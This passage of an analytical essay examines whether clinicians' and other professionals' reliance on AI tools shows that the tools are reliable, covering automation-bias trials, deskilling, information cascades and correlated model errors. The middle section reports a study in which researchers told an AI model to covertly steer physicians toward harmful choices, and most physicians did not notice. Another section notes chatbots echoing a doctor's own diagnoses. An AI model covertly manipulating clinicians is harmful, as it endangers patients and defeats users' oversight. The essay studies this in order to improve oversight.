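We can use these figures to estimate how often the radiologists agreed with the suggestions. When a suggestion was right, a correct rating agreed with it, so inexperienced radiologists agreed with 79.7% of right suggestions. When a suggestion was wrong, 80.2% of their ratings were wrong. Some of those ratings may also have differed from the suggestion, so they agreed with at most 80.2% of wrong suggestions. If they agreed with that many, their agreement was no evidence that a suggestion was right. Very experienced radiologists agreed with 82.3% of right suggestions and at most 54.5% of wrong ones, so their agreement had a likelihood ratio of at least 1.5.

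The effect is probably smaller in ordinary practice, because no patient's treatment depended on these ratings and, as Sánchez points out, real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. However, so many errors gave the radiologists more chances to become suspicious. The table also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, without a baseline for reading alone. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly by themselves, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points, and right suggestions raised it by about 20.

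A 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour measured how accurately clinicians evaluated cases of acute respiratory failure with and without AI. According to Bihorac, the 457 US clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to help.

The case of the woman with drooping eyelids comes from a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 and described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half got the recommendations unchanged, while the other half got a set in which the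 researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six.

Physicians who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, and those who received altered ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 8 to 20. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the drop on those cases may have been about twice as large.

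NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of physicians consulted ChatGPT both in the group that received good advice and in the group whose advice was wrong half the time. Counting use alone would therefore have shown little difference between the groups. But six cases gave the physicians little chance to lose confidence in the tool, and they might well have stopped using it after a few months.

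The trial is weaker evidence about the effect of training, because every physician in it had taken the course. Ashoo (2026) writes in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that the training made no difference to automation bias, but untrained physicians might have done even worse.

Ashoo also describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians looked for false statements in medical information that GPT-4o had generated. The clinicians found 15.8% of the false statements, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. At that detection rate, 10,000 uses with no reported errors are only about as much evidence of reliability as 1,600 such uses would be if clinicians caught every error.

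### Messages that doctors sent

Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a more routine task, replying to patients. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics answered 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four drafts contained errors, and the researchers looked at whether the physicians fixed them before sending.

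According to the medical reference service epocrates, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to address the errors adequately. Yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe, and 80% said the drafts reduced their mental workload.

If seven to nine physicians sent each draft unedited, then four to eight others edited it but left the error in. A hospital that counted edits as a sign of careful review would have credited the physicians who edited with catching an error they missed. However, the study had no group writing replies from scratch, and doctors make mistakes in those too.

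### An AI system told to mislead

Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested a much more extreme situation in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*. They had 225 physicians from 42 countries, all working in neurocritical care (the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions), make decisions about real, anonymised cases with help from an AI model. Each physician used the same model in two conditions, one in which the researchers had instructed it to steer physicians towards correct options and one in which they had instructed it to steer them towards harmful ones. The physicians didn't know about either instruction.

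When physicians used the misleading model, they made the harmful choice in 49% of the decisions the researchers had targeted, compared with 2% when they used the helpful one. Correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. More experienced physicians had no clear advantage, even though these cases were in their own field. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the misleading model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians suspected that it was steering them.

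Errors chosen to be persuasive and defended through a whole conversation are more dangerous than ordinary ones, so the 49% is closer to a worst case than to an estimate of what happens on a normal ward. But 141 experts found nothing unusual, which seriously weakens the claim that doctors can tell within a handful of queries whether a tool is good enough.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

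The experiments so far mostly concern errors of commission. Sánchez describes a study of errors of omission, in which researchers tracked the eye movements of ten people who read mammograms for Britain's National Health Service. Each reader examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

This study was small, and its readers saw many more AI errors than they would in practice. Still, the drop would be explained if readers treated unmarked images as probably clear. Those readers' experience of the software would then be misleading. When the AI misses a cancer and the reader then misses it too, the reader sees an apparently normal mammogram that the software also left unmarked. The error comes to light only if the woman later develops symptoms or another reader looks at the image, and by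 then the first reader may not connect it with the software.

All of these experiments tested clinicians, so the results may not hold for lawyers and scientists. The court cases about invented citations show that some lawyers accept wrong output, but not how often a typical lawyer would.

### Experts who resist bad advice or ignore good advice

Experts don't always follow AI findings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in weakened blood vessels). The AI reported false findings on some scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI, so the false findings had no visible effect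 on them.

Thirty readings per group is very few, and the result conflicts somewhat with the mammogram experiment, in which even very experienced radiologists did much worse after a wrong suggestion. The tasks might explain the difference, since a false aneurysm is a marked spot that an expert can inspect directly, while a BI-RADS rating is a judgement about how suspicious the whole image looks. *Black Box Warning* mentions an older study in which automated heart tracings wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases.

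Doctors can also be too reluctant to take advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so physicians could have done far better by copying its answers. The trial didn't establish why access helped so little, but some physicians may have prompted GPT-4 badly, and others may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

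People may under-use a tool because they have seen it fail. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people can rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. This slightly supports treating reliance as evidence of reliability, because it suggests that visible errors drive users away. But a good tool could lose users over a few obvious mistakes while a worse one with subtle mistakes keeps them.

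According to Medical Economics, a trade magazine, an August 2026 essay in JAMA argues that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it also does better than the two together, so doctors who try to correct its errors are likely to make care worse. If that is right for some task, frequent overrides would be evidence of doctors' mistakes more than of the tool's.

A tool can do good overall even if its users show automation bias. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who read mammograms with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard arrangement of two readers. This was a net gain, even if they missed some cancers because the AI missed them.

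A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time alone, 95% of the time after right advice and 40% of the time after wrong advice. With a tool that is wrong a share $e$ of the time, the doctor's accuracy is

$$0.95(1-e) + 0.40e = 0.95 - 0.55e$$

This is above 80% whenever $e$ is below about 27%. The doctor would be right to keep using a tool with an error rate of 20%, even though wrong advice halves their accuracy. But as with the lawyer who drafts memos with AI, continued use shows only that the error rate is below the break-even point. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* mentions a study of 223 health professionals in which right advice improved the chance of a correct decision roughly tenfold (presumably the odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold), and wrong advice pushed accuracy below what people managed without AI.

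### Loss of skill

People who come to depend on a tool may get worse at doing the task without it, which would leave them less able to check the tool's work. In July and August 2026, Sánchez searched for direct evidence of this among doctors and found only one study, published by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025.

Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After the AI arrived, doctors used it in some colonoscopies but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its arrival and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed these 1,443 procedures. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI arrived and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

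This is an observational study, so the AI's arrival may not have caused the drop. The patients might have differed between the two periods, especially if doctors began to reserve the AI for those who seemed more likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several differences between patients and still found a decline, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts. Perhaps the doctors had only become less vigilant on days without the AI, and would soon have recovered if they had lost access to it permanently.

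Later work on students doesn't settle the matter. Bihorac describes an experiment in which Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 496 medical students in China to different kinds of AI help, or to none, and tested them on one difficult case a week after taking the tools away. Of the students whose AI had only asked them to explain their reasoning, 24.6% got the diagnosis right, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask the AI for answers from the start and 9% of those who had no AI. In this experiment, students who could ask for answers don't seem to have learned less than students who worked alone. But more than a fifth of the students are missing from the analysis, and students still learning a skill may differ from doctors who already have it.

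A loss of skill could also make a tool look better than it is. In Poland, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If doctors using the AI consistently found adenomas in 34% of patients, its apparent benefit would grow from 5.6 to 11.6 percentage points without any improvement in the software. Doctors who noticed how much worse they did without the AI would have a good reason to keep it, and an onlooker might wrongly take their reliance as a sign of its accuracy.

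### Doctors' errors and chatbots' errors

A December 2026 paper in JAMA Internal Medicine argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up rather than cancel out (Seugling, 2026, *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*). This disputes a common defense of human review of AI, that doctors and chatbots make different mistakes and so can catch each other's. The paper doesn't measure how often errors combine this way.

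Part of the reason may be that a chatbot's answer depends on what the doctor tells it. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, which Bihorac summarises, 70 US physicians worked through written cases with an AI system, some giving their own diagnoses first and others seeing the AI's first. The researchers looked more closely at 58 exchanges. The AI's answer included all three of a physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had already seen them, but in only 3% when it answered first.

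Suppose a doctor's list leaves out the correct diagnosis in 10% of cases, and a chatbot working independently also misses it in 10%. Both then miss it in 1% of cases. If the chatbot instead repeats the doctor's list half the time, both miss it in 5.5%. The doctor would also feel more confident in those cases, because the chatbot agreed.

Everett and colleagues' results suggest that this worry may not always matter much in practice. Physicians who gave their diagnoses first averaged 82% on the reasoning score, and those who saw the AI's first averaged 85%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. An AI answer can include all of a doctor's ideas and still add one they missed. But when a doctor reports that a chatbot usually agrees with them, the value of that agreement as evidence depends heavily on whether they told the chatbot what they thought.

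### Deciding first and other remedies

The obvious remedy is for professionals to form their own judgement before they see the tool's output. According to Bihorac, W. Michael Brode's review in JAMA Internal Medicine recommends this and recommends that developers build it into their software. This review is probably the paper that Seugling discusses. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people commit to an answer first reduced over-reliance.

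Tests with doctors have been less encouraging. In an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues that Bihorac describes, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI system gradually became less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. It could still have reduced errors of commission, in which physicians follow wrong advice, because physicians who stick to their own judgement may also reject more good advice, and the two effects could offset each other.

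Warnings may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light showing how accurate three other models rated each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

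The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, because the same physicians saw both. The traffic light also depends on the other models recognising the error, and they may be better at spotting errors that researchers inserted into a recommendation than mistakes they would make themselves.

Deciding first could be useful even if it doesn't make physicians more accurate, because it creates better evidence about the tool. Bihorac suggests that a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool should have the physician and the AI each record an impression of the same case before seeing the other's, and then look at what happens when they disagree. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time before seeing the output, the physician's errors are independent of the tool's, and the two never give the same wrong answer. They would agree on 76% of cases if the tool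 is wrong 5% of the time, and on 68% if it is wrong 15% of the time. This 8-point gap is about three times the 2.7 points by which acceptance fell among users who accept most wrong outputs, and it doesn't depend on the physician noticing any of the tool's errors. Agreement would be less reliable evidence if physicians and the tool tended to get the same cases wrong.

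## Correlated failures and the number of independent judgements

A thousand professionals' reliance on a tool is much better evidence than one professional's if each of them judged it separately, but hardly better if they copied each other or all miss the same errors. Most professions are probably somewhere in between.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting large numbers comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. Suppose an odd number $n$ of people vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with probability $p$, and their votes are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

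$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if $p$ is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time in a group of 11 and 98% of the time in a group of 101. If $p$ is below one half, larger groups do worse, and when each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is wrong 98% of the time.

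The theorem requires voters to be independent, meaning that, whichever answer is correct, one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Two good doctors can meet this condition and still often agree, because both are often right.

Both conditions are doubtful when professionals judge an AI tool. If an unreliable tool makes errors that are hard to see, most of its users may think it reliable, and asking more of them only makes it more likely that the majority is wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, also argue that the two conditions are in fundamental tension. Suppose many doctors have read the same misleading study of a tool. Their opinions aren't independent, because the study influenced them all. We could try to restore independence by considering only situations in which such a study exists, since the doctors' remaining differences might be unrelated. But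 in those situations most of the doctors are wrong, so the competence condition fails.

### How many judgements a thousand users are worth

Partial dependence is easier to handle with a formula that survey statisticians have used for decades. Suppose each of $n$ judgements has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judgements have correlation $\rho$. The average of all $n$ judgements then has an error with variance

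$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

If the judgements were independent, an average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ of them would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgements:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

| Average correlation | 10 users | 1,000 users | 1,000,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
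| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the correlation $\rho$ between users' judgements is 0.2, a thousand or even a million users provide about as much evidence as five independent ones. The effective number can't exceed $1/\rho$, however many users there are. Someone who wants better evidence should therefore look for users whose judgements are less alike, since ten independent users would provide twice as much evidence as the million.

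In the earlier example, one doctor's continued use of a tool had a likelihood ratio of 1.2. For a thousand independent doctors, the combined ratio would be a number with 80 digits. Five independent doctors give about 2.5. (This is only a rough translation, because the formula describes averages and not likelihood ratios.)

The 0.2 is invented, and the real correlation among doctors or lawyers who judge a tool could be higher or lower. It is probably above zero, though, because professionals copy each other, use the same tools, and share influences such as payment rules and the records software their hospitals own. Even when they use different tools, those tools tend to fail on the same cases.

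### When professionals copy each other

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a model of how sensible people can make the same mistake by copying each other. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) reviews the large literature that followed. An information cascade occurs when people act the same way whatever their private information suggests.

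Suppose doctors decide one after another whether to adopt a tool. Before any trials, the tool is equally likely to be good or bad. Each doctor tries it privately, and the trial gives the right impression two thirds of the time. Each also sees what earlier doctors chose, but not how their trials went. A doctor whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first doctor follows their own trial. If the second doctor's trial points the same way, they make the same choice, and if it points the other way, the evidence is balanced and they toss a coin. Both doctors therefore make the right choice with probability

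$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{9}$$

and the same reasoning gives a probability of 2/9 that both make the wrong one. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they choose differently, their choices cancel out, and the third doctor is in the same position as the first.

Suppose that the first two doctors both adopted the tool and the third has a bad trial. Two adoptions are 2.5 times as likely if the tool is good (5/9 against 2/9), while a bad trial is twice as likely if the tool is bad. The evidence still favours the tool by 1.25 to 1, so the third doctor adopts it. The fourth doctor knows that the third would have adopted it whatever the trial showed, and so learns nothing from that choice. The fourth therefore reasons as the third did, and so does everyone after them.

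The chance that no cascade has begun after ten doctors is about 0.05%. The cascade settles on the wrong choice with probability 2/7, or about 29%. A single doctor who relied only on their own trial would be wrong 33% of the time, so a thousand doctors do hardly better than one. If they had published their trials and followed the majority, they would almost certainly have been right.

For an onlooker, the likelihood ratio of a thousand doctors all adopting the tool is 2.5 (5/7 divided by 2/7), compared with 2 for one doctor's honest report of a good trial.

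Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on little evidence. Suppose somebody publishes a bad result from one more trial, no more accurate than the others. That lowers the ratio from 2.5 to 1.25. The next doctor whose own trial also gives a bad result lowers it to about 0.6 and rejects the tool. In laboratory versions of the game, players often follow their own information when, in theory, they should copy, which gives later players a chance to correct an early mistake.

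Doctors differ from the people in the model in another way that supports the argument from use. The people in the model choose once, but doctors who ask a tool 40 questions a month keep getting new evidence about it and can stop using it if they see its errors. Copying may therefore explain how an unreliable tool becomes popular better than it explains why the tool stays popular. To stay popular, the tool must have errors that are hard to see, or something other than accuracy must keep people using it. Copying may also be less common than the model assumes, if physicians give their colleagues' choices as little weight as they told the AMA they do.

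### One fault that reaches every user

Professionals who never talk to each other can still make the same mistake if they use the same tool. Suppose a thousand doctors each look up the dose of a drug in their own way, and 5% get it wrong. About 50 patients receive a wrong dose, but a pharmacist who sees prescriptions from several doctors may notice that one dose differs from the rest. Now suppose that all thousand use one tool that gets 5% of drugs wrong. They all prescribe the same wrong dose for one drug in twenty and the right dose for the others. The average error rate is still 5%, but a wrong dose no longer looks odd because every doctor prescribes it. The programming error in the brain-imaging package AFNI affected its users in roughly this way.

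A second opinion is also worth less if it comes from the same tool. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulates a similar problem in hiring, where each firm ranks job applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants ($0.75^{20}$) would get no interviews. When each firm picked a language model at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. If every firm had used the same model for the same job description, they would all have interviewed the same people, and 75% of applicants would have got no interviews.

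Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, and independent human recruiters might have rejected them too, so the 20% doesn't measure the models' mistakes. But the simulation does show that an applicant whom one model underrates can't count on a fairer rating from another firm's model.

### Separately built programs that fail together

Using several tools helps most if they fail on different cases. Engineers hoped to get this benefit in software through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification and the computer uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently and each fails once in a thousand runs, two particular versions will fail together once in a million.

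In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported a test of whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two US universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted each version only after it passed 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared the outputs with those of another version that had already passed several million tests.

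Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. Their individual failure rates imply that this would have happened about 130 times if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, and in their preliminary analysis all the shared faults involved students from both universities. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to pick a point and measure the angle between the lines to the other two, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student forgot one of those two angles. The students had not copied each other, but people working on the same problem can overlook the same thing.

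The experiment used student programmers and one small program, and supporters of N-version programming criticised it so strongly that the researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that a system built from multiple versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence implies, not that multiple versions were useless. The question has become practical again because AI has made it cheap to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

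### Why hard cases make failures coincide

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained mathematically why separately written programs should be expected to fail together. For each case $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. This measures how hard the case is. A program picked at random fails with probability $E[\theta]$, the average of $\theta$ over all cases. Two programs picked independently both fail on case $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$, so over all cases they fail together with probability

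$$E[\theta^2] = \bigl(E[\theta]\bigr)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

If the programs failed independently, the probability would be $(E[\theta])^2$. The extra term is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every case is equally hard. Otherwise, even programs written with no contact will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that 90% of cases are easy and 10% are hard, and that each program fails on 1% of the easy cases and half of the hard ones. A single program is then wrong 5.9% of the time. If two programs failed independently, both would be wrong 0.35% of the time. Because the same cases are hard for both, they are both wrong 2.5% of the time, about seven times as often. When one is wrong, there is a 43% chance that the other is wrong too. A majority vote of three programs is wrong 5.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for one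 program and 1.0% for a vote of three independent programs.

Adding more programs to the vote can even make it less accurate. If programs fail on 60% of the hard cases instead of half, one program is wrong 6.9% of the time. But the majority of a very large number of programs would be right on nearly every easy case and wrong on nearly every hard one, so it would be wrong about 10% of the time.

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could capture how programs fail together, since the chance of joint failure varies from case to case. The effective number of independent judgements varies too. A thousand doctors' judgements might be equivalent to hundreds of independent ones about how well a tool answers common questions, but to only one or two about how well it handles rare diseases that few of the doctors would recognise.

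### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models should be prone to this problem, since companies train them on much of the same text. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen among the three wrong options at random, they would have agreed 33% of the time. On another set of questions, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

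Some agreement above chance is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people taking the same test would also tend to pick them. It is more worrying that accurate models had more similar errors than inaccurate ones, even when different companies had built them. This may be because, as developers fix the mistakes peculiar to each model, the remaining mistakes are more likely to be on cases that are hard for all models. Knight and Leveson similarly suggested that software testing might catch the unusual faults and leave the common ones.

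In a later study, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) also found correlated errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For each pair, the answer that most of 100 people had given counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

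Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 90.9% of the time, instead of the 99.99% that independence would imply. Some sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some answers marked wrong may have been minority readings. But Kohli found that human disagreement about the pairs explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. This doesn't contradict Eckhardt and Lee, because the cases that are hard for models need not be the ones that people find ambiguous.

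*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in a professional subject. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but a lawyer who saw all 15 answers would usually have been unable to tell which were right.

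Asking one model several times doesn't solve the problem either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimation questions. The random variation between repeated answers was essentially independent, so averaging could remove it. But averaging would leave each model's typical error on a question, and these errors correlated across models at 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family weren't noticeably more alike than others.

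The best models now make fewer errors than most models in these studies, so the exact correlations may no longer hold. Still, a doctor who gets the same answer from two chatbots shouldn't treat it as two independent opinions. Disagreement is more useful, because it shows that at least one of them is wrong. For example, two separately written programs controlled the flaps and slats on the Airbus A310's wings, and if their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures.

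### Do followers add evidence?

Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* whether someone who can't judge a question themselves should side with the larger number of experts. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same beliefs, but we learn nothing new from their agreement.

Goldman proved this with likelihood ratios. Let $R$ be the claim that a tool is reliable, $X$ the observation that one doctor endorses it, and $Y$ the observation that a second doctor does too. Then

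$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid R)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not } R)} = \frac{P(X \mid R)}{P(X \mid \text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, R)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } R)}$$

The last fraction is what the second doctor adds. For a blind follower it is 1. It is also 1 for someone who follows the first doctor only 80% of the time, if that rate is the same whether or not the tool is reliable. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. If the second doctor follows 80% of the time when the tool is reliable and only 50% when it isn't, the fraction is 1.6.

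On Goldman's account, that could happen in two ways. The second doctor might test the tool without relying on the first at all, or might hear the first doctor's reasons, think of objections the first doctor had missed, and find that the tool survives them. Goldman therefore thinks it may be reasonable to presume some independence among scientists, who often criticise each other's views. But people in the same field are often influenced by the same third person, so we can't simply assume they are independent.

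Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, objects that followers' agreement can be evidence even when they don't judge the question themselves. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with Coady's example of weather forecasts. Suppose many sensible people believe a forecast because they know the forecaster has a good record. They may be good at judging meteorologists even if they are bad at meteorology, so their agreement is a reason to trust the forecaster more.

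Jennifer Lackey (2013) reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing two kinds of dependence. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives the example of Chad, a student who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad copies without thinking, his answer adds no evidence to hers. But if he first checks Beth's reasoning, or at least considers whether she is good at logic, Lackey calls his dependence autonomous and thinks his agreement does count.

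I think Coady and Lackey are right about these cases, but Goldman's formula can accommodate them. Suppose the first doctor is equally likely to be a good or a poor judge of tools. A good judge endorses 80% of reliable tools and 20% of unreliable ones, while a poor judge endorses half of each. If we don't know which kind of judge the doctor is, their endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. Now suppose a second doctor, who never tests the tool, follows only good judges. Their agreement shows that the first doctor is a good judge, which raises the ratio to 0.8/0.2 = 4. The second doctor has therefore added evidence, and the fraction in Goldman's formula is about 2.2. But more followers of this kind can't raise the ratio above 4, however many there are, because their agreement shows only that the first doctor is a good judge.

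Barnett argues that agreement we could have predicted with certainty is no stronger evidence than a single opinion. In Barnett's example, Dawn tells the sex of a chicken by its head movements, while millions of other people use its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says that a certain chicken is female and the millions say that it is male, an onlooker should think the two equally likely. The millions have good evidence for their method and aren't blind followers, but anyone who knew what one of them believed could have predicted what the rest would believe.

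Doctors who use one AI tool are in much the same position as the millions when the question is whether a particular answer is right. If a thousand of them give a patient the same dose because the tool suggested it, they count as one opinion, and a pharmacist who worked out a different dose independently may well be right. (In practice they may not all accept the answer, but automation bias makes it likely that many will.)

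The doctors can add more evidence on the separate question of whether the tool is generally reliable. Some will have compared its answers with what they already knew, and others will have learned how their patients fared. Even those who only followed a colleague may have chosen that colleague carefully. How much evidence the thousand doctors add depends on how many of them did any of this, and we can't tell that from a count of users.

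### The same mistake in seventeen fields

Scientists who use the same method can make the same mistake, even if they don't copy each other or use the same software. In 2023, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan surveyed research that uses machine learning to make predictions. They found that reviewers in 17 fields, including medicine and political science, had reported errors from data leakage in a total of 294 papers.

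Data leakage means that a model gets information during training or testing that it wouldn't have in real use, so its test score is too high. A researcher might accidentally put the same patients in the training data and the test data. Or the model might predict high blood pressure partly from whether someone takes drugs for high blood pressure. (Epic's sepsis model had a related problem when it used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis.)

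Kapoor and Narayanan also examined studies that predict civil wars. Several had reported that complex machine learning models did much better than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better.

In the original civil war papers, several research groups had in a sense separately confirmed the advantage of machine learning. But the groups shared a weakness, leakage, that pushed all their results in the same direction, and someone who had read only those papers might not have realized this. Leakage makes a model look better, so researchers have less reason to look for a mistake, and a journal may be more likely to publish the result. We can't tell from the 294 papers how common leakage is, because the survey collected known cases and not a random sample. But the papers show that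 researchers in very different fields can easily overlook the same problem.

### When a shared tool does no harm

Dependence isn't always a problem. If a thousand doctors adopt a tool because they all read the same excellent trial, their decisions are highly correlated and probably right. An onlooker should count the trial once and give the doctors' decisions no additional weight.

Professionals sharing a tool also doesn't weaken their evidence if they test it separately, because the tool is then what they are all trying to learn about. Suppose a thousand doctors each check ten of its answers on different cases, working out their own answer before looking at the tool's. If none of them finds an error and their checks are sound, that is 10,000 tests, and by the rule of three the tool's error rate is probably below 0.03%. If all thousand check the same ten cases, they have confirmed only ten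 answers, though thoroughly, and the error rate could still be as high as 26%.

The cases need to differ in the ways that affect the tool's accuracy. Outside tests of Epic's first sepsis model gave very different results, partly because the hospitals had different patients. A hundred more tests at one hospital would have measured the model's accuracy there more precisely, but they couldn't have shown how much it varied between hospitals.

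A large number of independent users can make a shared fault easier to find. Suppose a tool gives every doctor the same wrong dose, and each doctor has only a 5% chance of noticing. If a thousand doctors see the answer, about 50 will notice. Even if only 14% of those who notice report it, the chance that nobody reports it is about 0.1%. Once someone does, the company can correct the dose for everyone at once, whereas doctors who had each made their own mistake would have to correct it one at a time.

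Having more doctors use a tool makes its errors more likely to be caught only if the doctors have separate chances of noticing them. If a wrong answer contradicts a warning that some doctors remember, a group of a thousand will almost certainly include someone who notices. But if the answer matches something false that they all learned in medical school, all thousand are likely to miss the error.

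## Professional use compared with benchmarks and trials

Many doctors may all miss an error that a tester would find quickly, because the tester has worked out the right answer first. The cheapest test of this kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers can also have experts grade answers without knowing which system wrote them, or randomly assign people to work with or without a tool and compare the results.

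| Evidence | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Professional use | Whether people keep acting on a tool's output in real work | Usually nobody records the right answer |
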